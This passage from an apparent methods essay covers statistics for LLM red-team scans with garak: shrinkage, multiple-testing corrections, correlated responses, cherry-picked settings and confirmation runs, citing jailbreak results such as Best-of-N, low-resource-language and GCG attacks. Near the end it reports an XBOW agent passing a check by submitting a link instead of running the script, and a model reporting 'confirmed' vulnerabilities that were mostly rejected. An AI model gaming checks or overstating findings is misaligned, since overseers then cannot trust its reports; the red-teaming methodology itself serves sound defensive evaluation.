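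One of their examples compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning. The hierarchical model gave differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, which isn't surprising with 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark. Another example uses 11,650 results from four LLMs on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted these data better than a plain binomial one. The prompts in a scan could easily show the same pattern. These examples can't show how many false findings the method prevents, because nobody knows the true rates.

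In work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply related models to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. Their paper, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates an LLM's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the models' estimates of accuracy on the wider population were about as high as simple averages, but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, though the models provide ways to check some of them.

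*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to a scan. They ran four sets of garak prompts against two small LLMs, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, with 25 responses per prompt. Their model groups prompts with similar meanings and gives each group a single success rate. This reduced prediction error by 4% to 73% and lowered Mamba's estimated rate on one set of prompts from 31% to about 26%. But each group's rate has its own uniform prior, so the data from one group doesn't affect the estimate for another. The results support modelling how prompts are related, but they don't test whether the estimates for 200 pairs should shrink toward a common rate.

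Attack categories may also be weak predictors of attack success. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) modelled attack success against five LLMs. Its statistical model explained about 6% of the variation without the effects of target LLM, prompt template and risk domain, and about 10% with them. Much of the rest is probably the randomness of single attempts, which no model can predict. Still, if categories explain little, adding a category level won't make the estimates much more precise.

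### One severe weakness among many harmless pairs

Shrinkage can also hide a real problem. Suppose a pair produces 8 hits in 10 responses. With Beta(1,49) as the common distribution, the estimated hit rate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%, because that distribution gives almost no probability to rates near 80%.

A baseball example from Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, shows how much the choice of distribution matters. It uses 18 players' first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had the highest success rate, 0.40. A hierarchical model with a beta distribution lowered this to 0.32, and one with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale lowered it to 0.29. His rate for the rest of the season was 0.35. The raw figure was too high, as the winner's curse predicts, but both models overcorrected, and the second missed by as much as the raw figure did. With only 18 players, the data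 couldn't determine precisely how far to pull the rates toward the average.

Settings that suit benchmarks can be badly wrong for scans. In their comparison of GPT-4o and Claude, Luettgau and colleagues initially assume that domains and benchmarks differ by roughly 0.1 in log-odds. On the same scale, the gap between a rate of 0.1% and one of 50% is about 7. If a tester copied that setting, the model would start by treating such a gap as nearly impossible, and a severe weakness with few responses might barely show in the estimates.

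One remedy is a common distribution with heavier tails, which allows for a few extreme rates. Suppose the tester assumes that 95% of pairs follow Beta(1,49) and that the other 5% could have any rate from 0 to 100%, all equally likely:

| Hits | Raw rate | Beta(1,49) | With 5% of pairs at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 20% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 8 in 100 | 8% | 6% | 6.1% |
| 8 in 10 | 80% | 15% | 75% |
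| 10 in 10 | 100% | 18% | 92% |

The severe weaknesses are now clear, and the estimate for the pair with 8 hits in 100 hardly changes. The estimate for the pair with 2 hits in 10 rises to 8.5%, so the tester loses some protection against chance results.

Grouping pairs by attack type also helps. A simple hierarchical model treats pairs as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the tester has no reason to expect one to be worse than another. That assumption is hard to believe for a scan that covers both profanity and malware. Gelman and colleagues say they wouldn't want to model a study with five outcomes, three treatments and eight subgroups as 120 exchangeable groups. They acknowledge that more complicated structures like this need further research.

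The tester should also check the fitted model against the scan. If Beta(1,49) were right, 8 or more hits in 10 would occur in about one pair in 50 million, so a single such pair is enough to reject it. The tester can also compare how well different models predict data left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared models with and without pooling across tasks in this way, for a trial with five laboratory tasks, and selected a pooled one.

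A confirmed failure stands whatever the estimated rate, and printing the raw counts next to the estimates keeps it visible.

Shrinkage does not correct detector bias. The harmless pair in the earlier example has a detector with a 5% false positive rate, which produces 25 hits in 500. With Beta(1,49), the pair's estimated rate is 4.7%, and the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 2% is close to 1. If many pairs have such detectors, the common distribution shifts upward, which also raises the estimates for pairs with good detectors. The tester can account for this bias by including each detector's measured error rates in the binomial step.

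### What replaces the error guarantee

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR whatever the pairs' true rates are, as long as its conditions on dependence hold. A hierarchical model is more specific because it gives a probability for each pair, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on how well the model's common distribution describes the true rates.

Suppose a tester knew that 20 of 200 pairs had a true ASR of 3.3% and the rest had a true ASR of exactly 2%. A pair with 16 hits in 500 would then have a 34% chance of being one of the 20. The chance would be 80% with 20 hits and 95% with 23. An FDR procedure doesn't give this probability for a single pair. The tester can also get an FDR for a list of pairs by averaging each pair's chance of not being one of the 20. If a list has one pair with 20 hits and one with 23, the expected false share is the average of 20% and 5%, or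 12.5%.

But if only two of the 200 pairs had a true ASR of 3.3%, the chance would be 27% for the pair with 20 hits and 63% for the pair with 23. A real model has to estimate from the scan how many pairs have problems, which is difficult when their rates are so close to the harmless ones. Wen (2018), in *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control*, shows that Bayesian and frequentist methods can achieve equivalent FDR control in large samples under a standard model with known parameters. Wen also argues that Bayesian methods that assume a particular distribution need rigorous checks after fitting to make their FDR control robust.

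A Bayesian model likewise controls the FWER only under some conditions. In simulated clinical trials, *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) found that a hierarchical model's FWER stayed within the intended 2.5% and fell as the number of outcomes increased, even though the threshold for each outcome stayed the same. But *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) shows that the FWER of a Bayesian analysis can depend on the prior probabilities that the researcher assigns to the competing hypotheses.

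Gelman and colleagues accept that FDR control may make particular sense in genetics, where researchers expect a few real effects among a vast number of zeros. A scan of a well-trained LLM may resemble genetics more than a comparison of schools, since many of the scan's pairs will have true rates close to zero. A tester who must publish a list with a stated error rate still has good reason to choose the pairs with Benjamini-Hochberg. The tester could then report each pair's rate from a hierarchical model, because the raw ASRs of flagged pairs tend to be too high.

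## Which tests belong together and how far they depend on each other

A correction for multiple tests depends on the number of tests, which is easy to change in a scan. garak can merge several reports on the same model, and garak's *analyze* suggests this for a scan run one probe at a time. If the family of tests were defined as "one scan", a tester could shrink it from 200 tests to one by running 200 separate scans, with the same prompts and responses.

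People who want every confirmed failure reported don't need to decide which tests belong together, because they make no claim about failure rates. A hierarchical model doesn't require a count of tests, but someone still has to make a similar judgement about which pairs share a common distribution.

### Choosing the family

In the hypothetical scan of 200 pairs, suppose that 20 pairs belong to one attack category, five named pairs can block a release, and the company scans a new version every month. The table applies a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level to each possible family. The last column gives the chance of flagging a pair with a true ASR of 3.3%.

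| Family | Tests | Hits needed in 500 | Chance of flagging the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that can block a release | 5 | 19 | 30% |
| One attack category | 20 | 21 | 16% |
| The whole scan | 200 | 23 | 7% |
| A year of monthly scans | 2,400 | 26 | 2% |

Correcting tests in small families detects more vulnerabilities, but it raises the chance of a false finding somewhere in the scan. If the tester corrects ten categories separately, each has at most a 5% chance of containing a false finding, but the chance that at least one of the ten does can be about 40% if the categories are independent. Separate correction is fine for a malware team that reads only the malware results, but not for an executive who reads all ten lists.

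The most defensible family is the set of tests whose results could have led to the same claim or decision. If a summary says "the scan found 12 weaknesses", any of the 200 pairs could have been among the 12, so the family is the whole scan. If a release is blocked when any of five pairs fails, the family is those five pairs. For a claim about every regression found this year, the family is all 2,400 of the year's tests. A team can also use one scan for two purposes, applying Holm's procedure to the five blocking pairs and Benjamini-Hochberg to the other 195.

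The same principle helps when comparing models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes a grid of eight models and five prompts, which gives 780 comparisons if the tester compares every model-prompt combination with every other. A team that has already chosen a prompt and is only choosing a model needs 28 comparisons.

It also partly addresses Perneger's complaint that a blood count shouldn't be judged normal because the doctor also ordered a platelet count. Adding a fourth pair tightens the threshold for the first three only if that pair could have produced the same claim. The verdicts are still somewhat arbitrary, since two teams with identical data can reach different verdicts on the same pair if they had different decisions to make. That is easier to accept in a release rule than in a statement about what the model does.

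The tester has to define the family before seeing the results. A pair with 20 hits in 500 has a p-value of 0.0031, which counts as a finding in a family of five, where the threshold is 0.01, but not in a family of 20 or 200. Someone who already knows the hit count can get either verdict by describing the decision in a way that makes the family smaller or larger. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that laboratories register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment, so that nobody can reframe the result afterwards.

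FDR control can also tempt people to enlarge the family. In the earlier example with ten p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg flagged five pairs and left out the one at 0.034. If we add five pairs for old attacks that are known to work, with p-values near zero, the pair at 0.034 is flagged too, because it now ranks 11th of 15 and its threshold is 0.037. Holm's procedure would still flag the same three of the original ten, because it tests the five added pairs first and then applies the same thresholds to the original ten as before.

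### Pairs that err together

Several features of a scan make probe and detector pairs depend on each other. With extended detectors switched on, two or more detectors score the same responses. The product-key probe, for instance, has the detector Win5x5 and an extended detector, MitigationBypass. Some summaries then count the same response more than once. In scans organised by the attacker's intent, garak pools its counts over probes and detectors, so 500 responses scored by three detectors count as 1,500 evaluations.

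Probes can also share material. The encoding probes in garak, which disguise text in codes such as Base64, take their payloads from one common setting. If the model is bad at refusing one of those payloads, that same weakness may show up in the results of several probes.

The expected number of false findings is the same with or without this dependence, but they are distributed differently over scans. Suppose all 200 pairs are exactly at the tolerance, each has a 5% chance of a false finding, and the pairs come in groups that always err together:

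| Arrangement | Expected false findings | Chance of at least one | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent pairs | 10 | more than 99.99% | 10 |
| 40 groups of 5 | 10 | 87% | 11 |
| 10 groups of 20 | 10 | 40% | 25 |
| One group of 200 | 10 | 5% | 200 |

Positive dependence therefore lowers the FWER and makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. Ten groups of 20 are effectively ten tests, so a threshold of 0.005 would be enough. A pair would then need 20 hits instead of 23, and a pair with a true ASR of 3.3% would have a 22% chance of being flagged instead of 7%. The evalstats paper makes this objection to simple corrections when conditions share test items. The gain is probably smaller in a scan, where most probes have their own prompts.

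The clustering also makes false findings more convincing. If twenty flagged role-play pairs share prompts or a detector, a single chance error could have produced all of them, yet together they look like strong evidence of a general weakness to role-play. An FDR limit of 5% gives little assurance about that scan, because it applies to an average over many scans, including many with no false findings.

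### Five responses to one prompt

Dependence within a pair is a bigger problem than dependence between pairs. The p-values so far were calculated as if the 500 responses were independent, but the responses come from 100 prompts, with five responses each. If a prompt works once, it will often work again.

Let *r* be the correlation between the results of two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if one result tells the tester nothing about the other, and 1 if every prompt either always works or never does. With *k* responses per prompt, the variance of the measured ASR is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

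design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*.

With five responses to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between responses to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 500 responses then carry as much information as 500 ÷ 4.2 = 119 independent ones. Collecting more responses to the same prompts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 independent responses. Sending 500 unrelated prompts once each would give 500 independent responses.

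The effect on false findings is large. Suppose a pair has a true ASR of 2%, and its prompts' individual rates follow a beta distribution that gives a correlation of 0.8. The pair will reach the uncorrected threshold of 16 hits about 18% of the time instead of 4.7%, and the Bonferroni threshold of 23 hits about 4% of the time instead of 0.025%. Over 200 such pairs, an uncorrected scan would average about 37 false findings. A scan with the Bonferroni threshold would average about eight, nearly as many as an uncorrected scan with independent responses. Dependence between pairs doesn't change the expected number of false findings, but dependence within a pair makes its p-value too small, and correcting for 200 tests doesn't fix that.

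How much this matters depends on which prompts the rate is meant to describe. A claim about how well a jailbreak technique works covers other prompts of the same type, so the choice of these 100 prompts is a source of chance error. The standard error for an ASR of 2% is then about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 500 independent responses. A team that reruns the same prompts after a fix can limit its claim to these 100 prompts. Differences between the prompts then don't add to the chance error, and the standard error drops to about 0.3 points.

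Dependence also weakens the evidence from a clean result. If all 500 responses are harmless and independent, the tester can be 95% confident that the true ASR is below 0.6%. If responses to the same prompt always have the same result, that limit rises to about 3%, so the pair's true ASR could still be above the 2% tolerance.

garak's standard output gives a rough idea of the correlation. With a pooled ASR of 2% and five responses per prompt, hit@5 would be about 9.6% if the responses were independent, and 2% if the same prompts worked every time.

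A report also has to specify whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant to claims about deployment, because users receive responses.

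Neither count works for an attacker who adapts. If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the previous reply, Kaur counts that as one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or seed. The same should apply to garak's tree-search probes if they use earlier responses to decide what to try next.

The 100 prompts may not be independent of each other either. For example, the prompts in one garak probe that Llewellyn and colleagues studied ask the model to repeat a word, such as "poem", forever. Their grouping of similar prompts suggests that the raw count overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 100 prompts would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. These figures come from small probes, with 36 to 64 prompts each. Prompts that are similar according to a language model also don't necessarily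 succeed or fail together, but grouping them improved predictions, which suggests that they often do.

Repeating the judge's verdict adds even less, because a judge that misreads a response will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests in which LLMs rated each item ten times. On the VerifyBench data set, ten ratings of an item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

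### Resampling whole prompts

A cluster bootstrap accounts for the correlation without estimating it. The tester resamples whole prompts with all their responses, as for the artificial scans in the Romano-Wolf procedure, and calculates the ASR for each draw. The middle 95% of the ASRs from thousands of draws gives a confidence interval. Because the responses to a prompt stay together, the interval reflects how much they resemble each other.

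Engineers at the job site Indeed compared five bootstrap methods on simulated LLM classifications with a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 inputs and five runs of each, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value in 95.2% of 2,000 trials. A method that also resampled the runs within each input had 98.9% coverage, but its intervals were about 30% wider than necessary. These simulations are an easy test because the correlation between runs of the same input was only about 0.025. At a correlation of 0.8, an interval based on resampling single responses would be less than half as wide as it should be and would contain the true ASR only about two thirds of the time.

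Correlations that high do occur. Indeed's engineers also ran five models five times each on maths and biology questions from a benchmark, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They estimated that the correlation between runs in the instruction's effect ranged from about 0 to 0.89. Using five runs instead of one roughly halved the width of the interval for Qwen 3 8B, but narrowed it by only 3% to 7% for Gemma 3 12B. All runs used a temperature of 0, so a tester can't infer the correlation from the temperature alone.

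garak computes bootstrap intervals by default, with 10,000 resamples, but its documentation doesn't state whether it resamples prompts or single responses. A user can find out from a pair in which two prompts out of 100 work every time and the rest never do, provided that the detector has no published error rates. Resampling responses would give an interval of about 0.8% to 3.4%, and resampling prompts would give 0% to 5%. Until someone has checked, it is safer to treat the printed intervals as possibly too narrow. The report file records every attempt, so a tester can also run a cluster bootstrap on it.

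Small probes need a method other than the bootstrap. The evalstats paper advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items because most of the versions it tested produced intervals that were too narrow. That threshold is well above garak's default minimum of 30. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own success rate, and warns against treating the reduced sample size as a real count in an exact binomial interval.

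### Choices made after seeing the results

Even an accurate count of pairs can leave out most of the tests a tester ran. garak lets users change the detectors, the cut-off for a hit, the random seed, the system prompt and the number of responses. With four detectors, three cut-offs and five seeds, each pair has 60 possible results, and a scan of 200 pairs has 12,000 possible results. A report that shows 200 of them looks the same whether the tester chose the settings beforehand or picked the most striking result for each pair.

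If a tester runs a pair five times with different seeds and reports the worst run, the chance of a false finding rises from 4.7% to 21%, assuming the pair is exactly at the tolerance and the responses are independent. A developer who wants a clean report can report the best run instead. A pair with a true ASR of 3.3% has about a 60% chance of being flagged in one run, but a more than 90% chance of passing at least one run out of five.

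Trying several detectors on the same responses adds less chance error than independent tests would, because the results overlap. But it makes bias worse, since the detector with the most hits may just have the highest false positive rate. Erez and colleagues compared garak's default detectors with an LLM judge and found that the choice of detector can make a large difference. Lowering a detector's cut-off can only increase the number of hits or leave it unchanged.

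The wording of instructions also affects scores. Indeed's engineers revised the instructions for their benchmark after a pilot on maths questions. Accuracy rose by four or five percentage points overall and by about 15 points for Llama 3 8B, while one model got slightly worse on step-by-step answers.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a study of LLM agents in commerce, illustrates how misleading selected results can be. In single runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the four largest effects averaged +229 on the study's welfare scale. In three new runs of each, the average was +37.6, with an interval that included zero, and one of the four effects had become negative. Single runs were unreliable even at the low temperature of 0.2.

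Some tools build such a selection into their scoring. According to *Reading the report*, part of Strands Agents' documentation for a toolkit that tests AI agents, an attack's score is the highest any judge gave it, and a test case counts as breached if any attack strategy succeeded. In the sample output, four of six attacks succeeded, but all three cases were marked BREACH. If three judges each had a 5% false positive rate and made independent mistakes, a harmless case tested with two strategies would have a 26% chance of a false breach.

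The toolkit documents this rule and keeps each judge's score, so a tester can treat the maximum as a single detector and measure its false positive rate on labelled responses. Readers can't correct for undisclosed choices this way, because they don't know how many there were. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing settings on a pilot sample, writing them down, and then collecting new responses for the reported results. Similarly, Indeed's engineers present their ten intervals as exploratory and say that for firm conclusions they would have fixed the number of runs beforehand and corrected for multiple comparisons.

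### A new scan for every model update

A company that scans every update keeps adding tests without knowing how many there will eventually be. If each release decision is separate from the others, the tests for each release can form their own family. With an FWER of 5% per release, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent releases can reach 46%, which a team may accept if it can clear up false alarms quickly. Separate families are less suitable for a running public list of regressions, because readers see the findings from all the scans together.

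Bonferroni doesn't work for such a list because it divides by the total number of tests. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) describes the simplest alternative, choosing significance levels that add up to no more than 5%, however many tests are run. A tester could use 0.025 for the first test and halve the level for each test after that. This keeps the FWER at 5%, but the tenth test has a level of about 0.00005, and later ones can detect almost nothing.

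Foster and Stine devised alpha-investing, a way to avoid running out of allowance for error. The tester starts with an allowance of at most 5%, often called wealth. A test at level *a* that finds nothing reduces the wealth by *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), so a tester who starts with 0.05 and finds nothing in a first test at 0.01 has just under 0.04 left. Each finding can add up to 0.05. As with the FDR, more findings leave room for more errors.

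Foster and Stine's guarantee covers a modified FDR, which is roughly the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. The ordinary FDR is the expected share of findings that are false. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) extended their method to a wider class of spending rules. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) presented what it describes as the first procedures guaranteed to control the ordinary FDR online. These procedures gain power if the hypotheses most likely to be rejected come first or arrive in batches. A tester could therefore begin each scan with the attacks that an update is most likely to have affected, as long as the order doesn't depend on the new results.

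All these papers predate LLM scanners, and scans don't fully meet their assumptions. Successive versions of a model are usually similar and are tested with the same prompts, so their p-values will be correlated. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) gives conditions under which alpha-investing controls the FDR with dependent p-values, and a tester would need to choose spending rules that meet them. The tests may also change during the year. A probe with new prompts is a different test even if it keeps its name, and garak's analysis tools are meant for reports from the same version of garak.

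If nobody fixes a known vulnerability, every monthly scan will find it again and earn more wealth, which loosens the thresholds for all the other pairs. This is the online version of padding a family with attacks known to work. A tester can avoid it by removing a pair from the sequence once it is on the list, and restoring it only after someone claims to have fixed the vulnerability.

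## What mistakes cost, and whether a repeat run can replace correction

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more weaknesses. Opponents of correction think the missed weaknesses matter more, because a missed jailbreak can do serious harm while a false alarm wastes somebody's afternoon. If they are right, the first scan should be lenient. A second run could then remove most of the false alarms, and correction might seem unnecessary.

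### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose a missed weakness does *R* times as much harm as a false alarm. If a pair has probability *p* of being a real problem, flagging it avoids an expected harm of *p* × *R* and adds an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so flagging is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + *R*).

In the hypothetical scan, 20 of the 200 pairs have a true ASR of 3.3% and the other 180 are exactly at the 2% tolerance. A tester who knew this could turn each cost ratio into a threshold:

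| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Hits needed in 500 | Real problems found, of 20 | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 23 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 18 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 16.8 | 37 |
| 50 | 10 | 19.4 | 98 |

Bonferroni's threshold of 23 hits makes sense here only if a false alarm is at least 12 times as bad as a miss, and few security teams would accept that. The uncorrected threshold of 16 hits suits a team that considers a miss two or three times as bad as a false alarm. If the team considers a miss 50 times as bad, the scan flags more than half of all pairs, so it hardly narrows the search.

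The right threshold also depends on how many real problems there are, which a tester doesn't know. If only two of the 200 pairs had a true ASR of 3.3%, the threshold at a ratio of 10 would be 18 hits instead of 13.

Some organisations set an explicit penalty for wrong findings. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the rules of a US government contest in which automated systems find and fix software flaws. The organisers multiply a system's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the accurate share of its submissions. A system that is wrong half the time loses about 6% of its points, and one that is wrong nine times out of ten loses 66%. If the hypothetical scan earned one point per real problem under this rule, the best threshold would be 14 hits, which would give about 15 real and 24 false findings.

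Treating every false alarm as equally harmful is a simplification, because readers get tired. Stenberg describes an example in *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts about curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet. In previous years, more than 15% of the project's security reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025, as people sent in more AI-generated reports, the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability. They stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

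Later in 2026 the reports to curl got much better, but they arrived at twice the 2025 rate, and the maintainers' workload was heavier than ever. They refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover, then prepared an October release fixing 22 vulnerabilities, one of them severe (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Accurate findings also take time to review, so a scan that flags 54 pairs may be too much for a small team even if most of the findings are real.

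### Screening first, then confirming

A second run makes a lenient first scan practical, because a false alarm then leads only to some extra calls to the model. At the 0.05 level, the first scan produces about 12 real findings and 9 false ones. Suppose the tester runs these 21 pairs again at the same level, with enough responses to detect a true ASR of 3.3% nine times out of ten. The second run keeps 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 real findings and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 false ones. About 4% of the remaining findings are false, compared with 43% after the first scan.

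This takes about 1,250 new independent responses per pair, with a threshold of 34 hits. For 21 pairs, that adds roughly 26,000 responses to the 100,000 in the first scan.

The improvement is easiest to see in odds. Before any testing, the odds that a pair has a real problem are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies the odds by the test's power divided by its significance level. That is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 for a positive in the first scan and 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 for a positive in the second, so the odds for a pair flagged by both are 24 to 1.

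Doctors use the same method. *Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies* (Weitkunat, Kaelin and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has HIV. If a first test has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, only 8.7% of the people it flags have HIV. If those people then take a different, equally accurate test, 90% of those who test positive again have HIV.

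The 4% figure depends on how many pairs have real problems. If only two of the 200 did, the same two runs would leave, on average, about 1.1 real findings and 0.5 false ones, so 31% would be false. If none did, the tester would have a 39% chance of confirming at least one false finding, assuming the pairs are independent.

The tester can restore a guarantee by correcting the second run, and this correction is much milder because it covers 21 pairs instead of 200. Bonferroni tests each pair at a level of 0.05 ÷ 21, or 0.0024. The second run would then keep six or seven of the 12 real pairs, and its FWER would be at most 5%. A tester who only wants to limit the FDR can apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the 21 new p-values and keep more pairs.

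*Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings* (Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini, 2013) points out that a result from the second run supports a claim about that run only. Claiming replication requires evidence from both runs, and the first run's p-values still need a correction for everything it tested. This matters in genetics, where an effect can exist in one population and not in another, and in scans where the two runs used different prompts or different versions of the model. If the model and the source of prompts are the same, both runs measure the same rate, and the second run alone can support a claim about it.

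### What the second run needs

The second test has to count only new responses. The false pairs passed the first scan because they reached 16 hits by chance, and reusing those responses carries the extra hits into the second test. If the tester adds 500 responses to each flagged pair and tests all 1,000 together at the 0.05 level, which requires 29 hits, about 32% of the false pairs will pass. If the tester counts only the 500 new responses, fewer than 5% will pass.

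The ASR from the second run is also the one to quote, because the winner's curse tends to inflate the first run's ASR for the findings it selected. Pooling the two runs can be more powerful, as Weitkunat and colleagues acknowledge, but the pooled test needs a threshold that allows for that selection.

The tester also has to set the rule for confirming a pair before the repeat runs, because picking the worst of several runs would produce false findings again, as it does in a first scan. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that a few successful replications can greatly increase confidence in a finding, but warn that this fails if the studies are too small or researchers publish only the successes. Of 166 reported links between genes and diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

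*Gut Microbiota, Inflammatory Bowel Disease and the Prioritization of Host Effector Genes* uses a rule fixed in advance. The researchers controlled the FDR in their first data set, which left 15 signals. They then tested those 15 in a second data set at the 0.05 level, without further correction, and required the effect to have the same direction in both.

Repeating a scan with new responses doesn't correct for a biased detector. The harmless pair from earlier, whose detector has a 5% false positive rate, would produce about 62 hits in 1,250 new responses and almost certainly pass the threshold of 34. Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of bias when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword matcher counted 144 of 150 attempts as successes, while an LLM judge counted four. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated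 the request back into English. A second run with the same keyword matcher would have counted the attack as successful again.

The second run therefore needs a different detector or a human reader. A person would have to read fewer than 400 responses from the first scan to check every hit in the 21 flagged pairs. Using a second detector takes less work, but it adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

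### Whether successful attacks work again

A real failure may not show up again on the next try. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that text prompts that had already broken a model did so again in only 30% of new attempts at temperature 1, and audio prompts in only 15%. An attack that works 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, so five refusals are weak evidence that the original finding was false. A tester would need 19 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work again.

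*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested repeatability without jailbreaks. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses to each request, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. The average falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help is counted as refusal, a two-label scheme closer to a scan's hit-or-no-hit scoring.

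Some of those changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at temperature 0 to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave conflicting verdicts on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on only 1 of 643 such requests.

Judge noise also explains the main result of *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026). The paper tested four jailbreak methods on five open models, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. Attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when the judge had to classify an attack as harmful ten times out of ten, compared with a single verdict. The drop vanished at a judge temperature of 0, so the experiment shows that the judge was inconsistent but provides little evidence about whether the model would fail again.

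The exact size of the drop is uncertain too. The paper gives the size of the prompt set as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, and with 10 prompts, a single changed verdict moves the ASR by 10 points. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten is also very strict. A response that the judge calls harmful 95% of the time would meet that requirement only about 60% of the time.

A rerun at temperature 0 can still give different answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at this setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching answers 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.5% of the time. When the answers do match, the rerun adds no new evidence about the model, so a confirmation run at temperature 0 needs new prompts.

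Small data sets and changed settings can make a real result seem to disappear. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, so two runs of that size can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance. They also ran GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, against Llama 3.1 8B in slightly different setups. With a system prompt, the ASR in reasonable setups ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the chat template and numerical precision. Without the system prompt, it was 47%.

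The number of attempts also has to stay the same. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a rewriting attack led a storytelling attack 64% to 32%. After they cut the rewriting attack's searches from five to one and gave the storytelling attack five responses per request instead of one, the rewriting attack trailed 16% to 66%.

### Proof that a program can check

Automated security testing of ordinary software can use a stronger form of confirmation. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about the security firm XBOW's tools, Dolan-Gavitt starts from the same problem as the HIV example. Vulnerabilities are rare, so asking an LLM whether a reported one is real produces many false positives. XBOW therefore requires its AI agents to supply evidence that ordinary code can check.

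One way to check whether an attack worked is to plant a long random string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have gained access, since guessing it is practically impossible. For a database attack, the agent supplies one request that should make the database wait one second and another that should make it wait five, and the checking program measures the difference in response time.

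These checks can fail. One check was meant to confirm that an agent could run a script on a target website, but the agent passed by submitting a link that contained the script. Checks can also confirm harmless behavior, such as a file server letting users read files it is meant to share. Requiring stricter evidence reduces false alarms but misses more flaws, so the trade-off between these two errors remains.

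Some LLM probes could work the same way. A tester can hide a random string in the system prompt and check whether an attack extracts it, or give an agent a fake login code and check whether the code reaches the attacker's inbox. No simple program can check whether a response contains usable advice on making a weapon, so an expert still has to read those hits.

The checker should also be independent of the system that made the finding. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* describes a 2026 scan of curl in which Anthropic's model Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, with low severity.

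### Pairs with no hits

A confirmation run can't recover weaknesses that the first scan missed. In the two-stage example, the first scan misses 8 of the 20 real problems and the second run misses about one more. Even when a pair has no hits, the result only puts an upper limit on its true ASR.

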